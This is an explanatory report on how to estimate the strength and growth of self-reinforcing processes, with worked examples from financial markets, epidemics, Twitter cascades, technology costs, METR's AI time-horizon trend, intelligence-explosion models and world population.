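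Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. Filimonov and Sornette had modelled the influence of an event with an exponential curve, which soon drops to almost nothing. Hardiman and colleagues found that the influence fades much more slowly, over days or even weeks, so a 30-minute window misses much of the triggering. They instead fitted a slowly fading curve to two months of data at a time.

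To test whether this could explain the earlier result, they simulated markets in which n was always exactly 1 but traders reacted faster every year, then analysed them with an exponential curve and 30-minute windows. The estimates came out below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published ones. They rose, even though the loop got no stronger, because more of the triggering fell inside the window as traders got faster.

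Filimonov and Sornette replied later that year in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013; journal version 2015). They pointed out that trading activity varies from day to day by a factor of two to five, and that two-month windows mix busy days with quiet ones. To test the effect of this mixing, they generated artificial events that were independent of one another, so the true n was 0, and copied only each day's average rate from the real market. When they fitted the model with a slowly fading curve, as Hardiman and colleagues had done, the estimate of n stayed around 1 for almost all of the 14 years.

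Suppose half of all days have about 100 events, the other half have about 300, and no event triggers another. The mean is 200 a day. The variance is 200 from ordinary chance plus 10,000 from the difference between busy and quiet days, for a total of 10,200, or 51 times the mean. The formula that assumes a constant outside rate then gives n = 0.86, although there is no loop.

Smaller changes in the outside rate are enough to inflate the estimate if some triggering is already present. Two simulated series, each with an n of 0.5 but with outside rates that differed by 40 per cent, gave an estimate of 0.9 when joined. Flaws in the records also inflated the estimate. The exchange sent out price changes in bundles, about one bundle a second in the early years, and giving the changes more precise times than the data justified could produce an apparent n of 0.86 from independent events. The usual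 check on how well a model fits the data did not reliably expose such errors.

Each side showed that the other's result could appear even in data where it was false. The reply undermines the claim that markets have always been at the threshold. But it doesn't show that 0.7 to 0.8 measures the whole loop, because short windows still miss slow reactions, as the 2012 paper acknowledged. *Hawkes processes in finance* also accepts that the exponential curve biased the original estimate. The flash crash result is suggestive, especially since n did not jump after the Greek downgrade, a clear push from outside, but two episodes are too few to establish a warning sign.

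In markets and well beyond them, analysts who use a long window of data mistake changes in the outside driver for the loop, while those who use a short one miss the slower part of the loop. No choice of window avoids both problems. Separate information about the driver helps more than a better-fitting curve. On 18 September 2007, for example, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by more than investors expected, so analysts know that the burst of trading that afternoon began outside the market. It also helps if the driver stops. Once a country closes its borders to infected travellers, cases fall by a quarter with each round of infection if R is 0.75, and keep rising by a quarter if R is 1.25.

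### Seeing only part of the process

Incomplete records usually cause the opposite error, making a loop look weaker than it is. In *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, Wilting and Priesemann (2016) examined a standard way of estimating R when a process is below its threshold and an outside source keeps it going. Analysts plot the count in each round against the count in the round before and measure the slope. If R is 0.9, ten extra cases in one round lead to nine extra cases in the next on average, so the slope is 0.9.

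This works only if the researchers count everything. In a simulated network with R at 0.9, the slope fell to 0.31 when they observed a tenth of the units and to 0.05 when they observed a hundredth, so a loop close to its threshold looked like no loop at all. The slope drops because a small sample varies by chance, and this variation doesn't carry over into the next round. Collecting data for longer doesn't help, because this happens in every round.

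Their correction is to compare rounds that are further apart. With complete data, the slope is R after one round, R² after two and R³ after three. Incomplete data multiply all these slopes by the same unknown factor. In the example with a tenth of the units, the slopes would be about 0.31, 0.28 and 0.25. All are far too low, but each is still 0.9 times the one before. This ratio is the correct R, and finding it doesn't require knowing what share of the cases went unobserved.

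The researchers tested the correction on measles in Germany, where they expected reporting to be nearly complete. The standard and corrected estimates of R were the same, about 0.88. When the researchers deleted cases at random, the standard estimate fell but the corrected one did not change. The correction made an even larger difference for recordings of 50 neurons in a cat's visual cortex, where it raised the estimate from 0.27 to 0.98. The higher value means that activity lasts for hundreds of milliseconds instead of fading almost at once.

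The proof assumes that the process has settled around a steady level and the observed share stays constant. A rising outside source typically pushes the estimate up, as it does in markets, so Wilting and Priesemann added tests to reject records that showed signs of one.

Missing some cases does not bias an estimate of the growth rate if the share missed stays constant. If doctors always find one infection in ten, reported cases double when actual infections do. But if a testing campaign raises that share to two in ten, reported cases double even when the number of infections stays the same, and the increase can be mistaken for the growth of an epidemic.

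### Judging a cascade while it runs

On social media, researchers can often see much more of the process, including how many people had a chance to pass something on. In *SEISMIC*, Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015) used this information to estimate whether a Twitter post was above or below its threshold at a given moment, and how many people would eventually share it.

The SEISMIC method divides the number of recent reshares by the number of followers who have had time to react. The result is the probability that someone who receives the post will pass it on. Multiplying it by the average number of followers gives R.

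Suppose two posts each have 100 reshares, and people who share posts have 200 followers on average. The first post came from a celebrity, and 50,000 followers have had time to react, so the probability of a reshare is 0.2 per cent and R is 0.4. This post owes its reshares to a large initial audience and is already dying out. Only 10,000 followers have had time to react to the second post, so the probability is 1 per cent and R is 2, which means it is spreading by itself.

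Below the threshold, the method can also predict the final total. If another 10,000 followers of the first post have yet to react, about 20 of them will share it. Including the reshares that follow, those 20 become 20/(1 − 0.4), or about 33. The post should end up with about 133 shares.

Zhao and colleagues tested SEISMIC on a complete record of Twitter from 7 October to 7 November 2011, which contained more than 3.2 billion posts and reshares. They selected about 166,000 posts with at least 50 reshares each. They used those from the first week to set up the method, then predicted the reshare totals for those from the next eight days. The median error was 25 per cent ten minutes after a post appeared and 15 per cent after an hour, although one prediction in twenty was still off by more than 62 per cent at the hour mark. A list of 500 predicted hits, based on each post's first ten minutes,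 included 78 of the 100 posts that were eventually shared most.

These results depend on a correction to the basic formula, which assumes that people remain equally likely to share a post for the rest of its life. Because posts get stale, the researchers multiplied the predicted future reshares by a factor fitted to the first week's posts, about 0.8 after ten minutes and 0.33 after six hours. They could fit this factor because they had the full histories of thousands of similar posts. They also included only posts with at least 50 reshares, which left out the great majority that failed at once, so the accuracy applies only to posts that had already caught on.

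The most serious limitation is that SEISMIC cannot predict a post's total while R is 1 or more, because the formula then gives an infinite answer. The real total is always finite, because interest fades and Twitter has only so many users, but the early reshares do not show when the spread will slow. *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018) reports better predictions than SEISMIC's from a related model. For a post that is still taking off, however, researchers can measure how fast it is spreading long before they can tell how far it will go.

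## How is the growth rate estimated from a short, noisy record?

The usual method is to take the logarithm of each value, fit a straight line to the logarithms over time, and use its slope as the growth rate. Estimating the uncertainty is harder, and the standard formula often gives a range that is much too narrow.

### Fitting a line to the logarithms

A quantity that grows at a steady rate g reaches x₀e^(gt) after t years, where x₀ is the starting level. Its natural logarithm is ln x₀ + gt, a straight line with slope g. A 10 per cent miscount changes the logarithm by the same amount whether the true figure is 100 or 10,000, whereas the largest values dominate a curve fitted to the raw numbers.

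Suppose a small firm sells 100, 150, 180, 310, 390 and 640 solar pumps in six successive years. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 4.61, 5.01, 5.19, 5.74, 5.97 and 6.46. The slope of the best-fitting line through them is the estimated growth rate, g, of 0.36 per year. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 / 0.36, or 1.9 years.

The ordinary regression formula gives this slope a standard error of 0.021. With only six points, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, so g lies between 0.30 and 0.42 and the doubling time between 1.6 and 2.3 years. The interval for the doubling time is best found by converting the two ends of the interval for g. If the lower end of the interval for g reaches zero, the doubling time has no upper limit.

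### When shocks persist

The regression formula assumes that each year's deviation from the line is independent of the others. This is reasonable for a miscount, which doesn't affect the next year's count. But if the firm signed up a large dealer in the fourth year and kept it, sales would be higher in the fifth and sixth years too. The formula would treat these three deviations as separate evidence about the slope, although they all had the same cause.

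The alternative is a random walk with drift:

ln x(t) = ln x(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change in the logarithm, and n(t) is a new random shock each year. Shocks never fade in this model, so each one affects the level in every later year.

The estimate of μ is the average of the yearly changes. The middle values cancel in the sum, so the average is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by the number of years. For the pump firm this is ln(640/100)/5 = 0.37, almost the same as before, but the uncertainty is larger. The yearly changes range from 0.18 to 0.54 and have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the standard error of their average is 0.16/√5 = 0.071, more than three times the regression figure. The interval for g is now 0.17 to 0.57, so the doubling time could be between 1.2 and 4.0 years.

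Six points can't show which model is right. If the process is a random walk, ordinary regression understates the standard error by a factor of roughly √(1.5n), where n is the number of points. The factor is about 4 for 10 points, 5.5 for 20 and nearly 9 for 50. This understatement grows with more data because the formula counts every extra point as new evidence. Unless there is a good reason to think that shocks fade, the wider interval from the random-walk model better reflects the uncertainty.

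### Testing the random walk on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of technologies. They first worked out how large its forecast errors should be. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and predicts the logarithm of the cost τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the average squared error, divided by K², is

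(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds to the forecast error every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and beyond that the error in the drift matters more. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K as well.

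The table gives the typical error, the square root of this formula, in multiples of K.

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

If a technology's yearly cost changes typically differ from the trend by about 10 per cent (K = 0.1), a 20-year forecast based on five of those changes is typically off by a factor of four, and one based on 16 changes is off by a factor of two.

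To compare the formula with real errors, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each possible year in a record, they estimated the drift using the previous five changes and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they analysed the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead.

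The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, probably because good years tend to follow good years. In an extended model, part of each shock carries over into the next year's change. A share of 0.63 matched the errors well, although direct estimates from the individual records averaged only about 0.25. The records are too short to determine the true share.

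Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Some of the trends changed, which can make older data misleading, but not often or severely enough for shorter records to give better forecasts overall.

The researchers used the full records to decide which technologies to keep. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which technologies would keep improving, so the results make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they would have been.

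Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar modules. From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, they estimated that prices fell by about 10 per cent a year, with K at 0.15. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. Treating the shocks as independent would lower that to about 1 per cent, because it ignores the tendency of good and bad years to cluster.

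### From the growth rate to R

In an epidemic, the growth rate g is usually easier to estimate than R. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains that estimating R directly requires detailed knowledge of how the disease develops and spreads, which researchers often lack early in an outbreak. They can instead estimate g from case counts and convert it to R.

The conversion R = e^(gT) works if every round of infection takes the same time T. In 2007, Wallinga and Lipsitch gave a general version for generation times that vary. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* writes it as

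1/R = ∫ w(a) e^(−ga) da,

where w(a) is the share of transmissions that happen a days after the infecting person caught the disease. People who caught it a days ago infect others today, but in a growing epidemic there were fewer new infections then than now, by a factor of e^(−ga). The integral averages this factor over all generation times. The faster the epidemic grows, the smaller the average is, and the more people each patient must have infected.

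Suppose cases double every three days, so the growth rate g is 0.23 per day, and the mean generation time T is five days. If all generation times are exactly five days, R is e^(1.155), or about 3.2. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, R is 1 + gT, or about 2.2. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the formula for the gamma family of distributions, which covers the cases in between. With a moderate spread (a shape parameter of 4), R is about 2.8.

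Variation in generation times lowers R because quick transmissions start new chains early, so each patient needs to infect fewer people to produce the same growth. At zero growth, however, R is 1 for every distribution of generation times. The sign of g therefore shows whether an epidemic is above or below its threshold, and generation times matter only for working out how far.

Measuring those times during an outbreak introduces another error. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* distinguishes the times the formula needs from those contact tracers observe. Tracers who start from new patients and look for whoever infected them will find too many short intervals, because in a growing epidemic most infected people caught the disease recently. In the exponential example, the observed mean would be 2.3 days instead of 5, and using it in the formula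 would give an R of 1.5 instead of 2.2.

### METR's time horizons

METR publishes a widely quoted growth rate for AI, based on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually much longer than the AI takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

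METR fits an exponential trend to the horizons of successive models, and considers an S-curve unjustified because it has seen no slowdown. In its original paper of March 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published new estimates (METR, 2026).

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, new tasks (95% interval) |
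|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (none given) |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days (none given) | 89 days (none given) |

The new figure for 2019 onwards still relies on old results for the models released before 2023.

These doubling times give very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The best model at the end of 2026 should manage tasks of about 22 hours if horizons double every 196 days, about 45 hours if they double every 131 days, and about 120 hours if they double every 89 days.

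### Why the window matters so much

A few individual models make the differences between the windows easier to understand. This table uses their release dates and their horizons on the new tasks.

| From | To | Days | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) | GPT-4o (5 minutes) | 426 | 0.5 | about 830 days |
| GPT-4o (5 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 287 | 3.6 | 80 days |
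| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 273 | 2.4 | 113 days |
| GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 986 | 6.5 | 151 days |

The horizon hardly changed for over a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, then rose twelvefold in nine months. A window that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period and includes all of the fast one. From GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 560 days. That is once every 93 days, close to METR's figure of 89. But a more recent window, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, gives slower growth.

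The scale may also explain part of the fast period. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The jump from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet included most of this easy range.

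We can estimate the uncertainty by treating growth as a random walk. Adding o3 (121 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes), which fall between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, makes six readings. After allowing for the uneven gaps between them, the range within one standard error of the 151-day estimate is about 106 to 265 days. This range is rough, and errors in the individual readings probably widen it a little. METR's own intervals are narrower because they measure how much the result would change with a new set of tasks, and don't allow for the possibility that 2024 was a lucky year.

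METR suggested in 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* calls that early estimate speculative, because it rested on six data points, but says the January update confirmed it. The update reused many of the same models and tasks, so the confirmation is weaker than it sounds.

Very short windows can produce startling growth estimates. In February 2026, akimakimov calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the previous six months on a personal blog, *AGI Progress Journal*. At that rate, horizons would grow about 260-fold in a year. Less than two weeks later, METR corrected the measurements used in the estimate.

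### When the measurements change

The correction, on 3 March 2026, fixed a mistake in regularisation, a setting that restrains the curve METR fits to each model's results. It lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Lowering only the recent end of the line makes growth look slower, whereas an equal percentage drop in every horizon would have left the slope, and so the doubling time, unchanged. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing, the doubling time between them would rise from 113 to 130 days.

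The new task set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. This is the main reason that the doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days.

A harder problem is that the test has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its success rate would fall to 50 per cent only on tasks longer than those in the set. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95 per cent interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is fixed at 60 minutes, that range alone allows a doubling time from 76 to 182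 days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further METR update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Because the tasks changed again, joining the new measurements to the old ones could create a jump or bend in the line that doesn't reflect a change in the models.

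Test tasks also differ from ordinary work, even when they are long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the 80 per cent time horizon (the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time) grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason for caution about what the horizon measures, but four months is too short to establish a different growth rate.

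### A checklist for growth rates

Four common errors can produce a convincing straight line with the wrong slope.

1. **Changing detection.** Growth in the share of cases that people detect adds directly to g. If infections double every 10 days while the share that doctors detect doubles over 30 days, reported cases double every 7.5 days. A second measure that depends less on testing, such as hospital admissions, can help to expose the difference.

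2. **Changing yardstick.** After any change in the test, analysts should measure some old cases again with the new method, as METR did for 14 models. They should then compare growth rates within each version of the test, without joining the two series. A test also needs enough difficult items to measure the best performers, or progress will seem to stop when the test runs out.

3. **Cumulative counts.** A running total can't fall, so it hides a slowdown. If new cases go 100, 200, 400, 800, 400, 200, the total goes 100, 300, 700, 1,500, 1,900, 2,100. It is still rising at the end, although new cases have halved twice. Each total also contains all the earlier ones, so any error persists and regression gives too narrow an interval. It is safer to fit the line to new cases.

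4. **Windows chosen after seeing the data.** People tend to start a window where the curve turns upwards, which makes growth look faster. Choosing the start date in advance avoids this, and reporting several windows shows how much the choice matters. A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a METR finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the same growth rate before and after it, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In such a case, analysts should fit both a jump and a change of slope, then check which one predicts the next few readings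 better.

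## Is the growth exponential, slower or faster?

As the level of a self-reinforcing process rises, its growth rate may fall, stay the same or rise. We can find out which by plotting the growth rate against the level. The answer hardly matters for a forecast of next year, but it can greatly change a forecast for fifty years ahead.

### One equation for all three cases

Economists usually write

dA/dt = kA^E,

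where A is the level, k is a constant and E is the total elasticity from the acceleration test. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(E − 1).

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so that growth starts at 10 per cent a year whatever E is.

| E | Level after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 |
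| 1.5 | 4.0 | infinite | – |

With E at 0.5, growth slows from 10 per cent a year at the start to 5 per cent by year 20. With E above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at a definite date. That date is 1/((E − 1)g) years away, where g is the starting growth rate. With g at 10 per cent a year, that is 20 years for an E of 1.5 and 100 years for an E of 1.1.

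In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help build better AI systems, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite this way. The equation must stop working by the date at which it gives an infinite value. Until it does, a hyperbola may still forecast a process much better than an exponential, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve.

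### Plotting the growth rate against the level

If both axes are logarithmic, the graph of the equation is a straight line with a slope of E − 1. A flat line means growth is exponential, a falling line means it is slower than exponential, and a rising line means it is faster.

You can plot the growth rate against the level by dividing the record into stretches in which the level roughly doubled, calculating the growth rate in each, and plotting it against the level in the middle of the stretch. If you used the level at the start instead, errors alone would make the line slope downwards, because a starting figure that is too low makes the calculated growth rate too high.

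The test needs a record in which the level has risen many times over. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 41 per cent if E is 1.5, but by only 7 per cent if E is 1.1, a change that ordinary fluctuations can easily hide. Suppose growth starts at 10 per cent a year, growth in individual years differs from the trend by about 10 percentage points, and we compare the average growth rate in the two halves of the record. If E is 1.5, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 15 years, when the level has risen 16-fold and is five years from becoming infinite on this trend. If E is 1.1, this takes about 55 years and a rise of nearly 3,000-fold. Monthly figures would hardly help, because shocks that persist affect every later reading.

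The plot can also mislead if an outside driver is growing. For example, a technology might have an E of 0.5 and progress at a speed proportional to the number of researchers. If that number grows by 5 per cent a year, the technology settles into growth of 10 per cent a year, and the plot is flat, as if E were 1. Dividing each growth rate by the number of researchers before plotting it removes the error. When growth is steady like this, Cunningham and colleagues instead use the ratio of the technology's growth rate to that of the number of researchers, which equals 1/(1 − E). Here the ratio is 10/5 = 2, so E is 0.5.

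For abilities, whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, which can equally be described as exponential growth in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counts of people or neutrons don't have this ambiguity, but calling growth in a test score "faster than exponential" means little without a reason for choosing that scale.

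### Working out E from the parts of a loop

When the record is too short for the plot, researchers can sometimes measure each link of the loop separately. They multiply the elasticities of the links along each loop, then add the products across loops.

For example, a workshop makes machine tools and uses them to make better ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that tools 1 per cent better make parts 0.8 per cent more precise, and that parts 1 per cent more precise speed up improvement by 0.5 per cent. This loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Engineers also learn directly from better tools, which contributes another 0.5. The total, 0.9, is below 1, so progress would slow down.

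Suppose that making the tools 1 per cent better also raises revenue by 0.4 per cent, and that 1 per cent more revenue pays for enough extra engineers to speed up improvement by 0.5 per cent. This third loop adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to E, bringing it to 1.1. The three loops can therefore sustain an acceleration together, although none of them could alone. A study that finds one loop too weak to sustain an acceleration does not show that the whole process is too weak.

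If several stocks accumulate side by side, addition is no longer enough. Suppose hardware and software each help to improve both themselves and each other:

| | Effect of 1% better hardware | Effect of 1% better software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of hardware progress | +0.5% | +0.9% |
| Speed of software progress | +0.4% | +0.5% |

The combined strength is the dominant eigenvalue of this table. If hardware rises by 3 per cent and software by 2 per cent, hardware progress speeds up by 0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.3 per cent, and software progress by 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2 per cent. Both results are 1.1 times the original changes, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and the system accelerates. Without the links between them, hardware and software would each have an E of 0.5.

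In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed this approach for networks of research sectors. They found that automating research can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas in two ways: progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. Estimates of these elasticities for AI are still rough.

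### Growth spurts

This gives E at one moment, and E can change as the level rises. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to progress in "growth spurts", in which E exceeds 1 for a while and then drops. E might drop, for example, because the parts of the work that AI improves stop being the ones that matter most.

A spurt can still have a large and permanent effect. Suppose the level starts at 1 and grows at 10 per cent a year, with E at 1.5 until the level reaches 10 and at 0.5 after that. The level reaches 10 in just under 14 years, when it is growing at 32 per cent a year. Growth then slows, returning to 10 per cent a year after another 14 years. By then the level is 100, whereas steady growth of 10 per cent would have brought it to about 15. Someone who correctly predicted that the acceleration would end could still have badly underestimated the level.

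### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^E, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. In general, if the speed of growth is some function f(A), gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is therefore

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

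If this integral is finite, and f(A) stays above zero all the way, the curve has an asymptote. This is the blow-up condition.

With E at 1.5 in the example above, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 20 years in total. With E at 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so the total has no limit.

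Some kinds of growth fall between these two. If dA/dt = kA ln A, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, so it goes up by the same amount with each doubling. Successive doublings then take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the level never becomes infinite. It follows a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^(kt).

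This could happen if A is the number of researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a technological "singularity", had preferred this equation in 2003 because it avoids an infinite result.

You therefore can't tell from a measured elasticity whether there is an asymptote ahead. If A increases at a rate proportional to A ln A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A. When A starts at 2.72, the elasticity starts at 2 and falls towards 1 without ever reaching it. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, A rises almost 600-fold in 20 years but has no asymptote. With the same initial growth rate and a constant elasticity of 1.1, A rises only ninefold in 20 years but has an asymptote in year 100. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for a coming explosion, and one below 1 as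 limited evidence against it. For a 20-year forecast, though, the 600-fold rise surely matters more than the asymptote in year 100.

### A floor on the generation time

The equations so far treat growth as continuous, as if each improvement immediately began producing more. But each round of the loop takes a generation time. Suppose the level starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current level. The level goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. In the continuous version of this rule, the level goes to infinity in a finite time. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so the level stays finite.

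A process with separate rounds can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines that design faster machines. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, all the doublings are complete after four years.

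Now suppose no round can take less than a month, because factories need that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take almost four years, and after that the speed doubles every month. At four years, machines are 64 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. Growth with monthly doublings is exponential, but it is still about 4,000-fold a year.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely, since even an automated research process has to train systems and run experiments. This is a good reason not to take literally results such as Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which produces a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. A floor removes the asymptote whether it is a second or a decade, so its existence alone doesn't imply slow growth. How fast growth can get depends on how low the floor is.

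### World population as a test

The best-known example of hyperbolic growth is the human population. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot dated "doomsday" to Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they collected 24 estimates of world population for years from 0 to 1958. The best-fitting curve had a growth rate almost exactly proportional to the number of people, which makes E about 2.

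"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, estimated world population as roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The paper argued that animals compete for food when crowded, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its own living conditions.

The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a firmer basis in 1993. In his model, each person has some chance of thinking of a useful invention, everyone can use it, and better technology feeds more people. He found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size for most of the last million years. He also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions, which started with more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations by 1500.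 This comparison is better evidence for the loop than a population curve because it tests the link between people and ideas more directly, but it covers only five regions.

### How good is the evidence for a hyperbola?

Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BC or in the year 1000. Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argued that most of the early figures are little better than guesses. He thought the record fitted a smooth curve about as well as it fitted long periods of roughly exponential growth, with jumps to a higher rate when farming began and again with industry. If growth did jump in this way, the fast growth of recent centuries came from a rare change in how people lived, and a smooth curve through the whole record would be of little use for predicting the next change.

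More recent fits give him some support. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth began as a slow exponential, gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) extends the curve that fits the years before 1700 and gets only about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number, so something changed around 1700 that the earlier curve does not capture. However, the finding that growth was already speeding up before 1700 relies on the early figures that Garfinkel distrusts.

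*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the equation behind the pre-1700 curve from a growth rate of (1 + Ky)/τ, where y is the population and K and τ are constants. While Ky is small, the growth rate barely changes and growth looks exponential. Once Ky is large, the growth rate is nearly proportional to population and growth looks hyperbolic. A long flat stretch in the growth-rate plot therefore doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth later.

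The date of the asymptote is also less certain than the 5.5-year error given in the 1960 article implies. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent in the formula changes from 0.99 to 1.17.

David Roodman of the foundation Open Philanthropy dealt with the uncertainty more carefully in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He modelled world economic output since 10,000 BC with an equation that allows faster-than-exponential growth and adds random shocks that affect all later years. This produces a range of possible futures and shows how surprising each historical figure would have been. In the median future, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman did not believe the date, but took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than his model predicted, and has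 recently been slower. Errors that run in one direction for decades, as these do, probably come from something missing in the model rather than from independent chance.

### What broke the loop

World population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1 per cent. The world now has a little over 8 billion people. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to finite resources, which the formula leaves out. But food per person rose while growth slowed, and birth rates fell first in the richest countries, where resources were least scarce.

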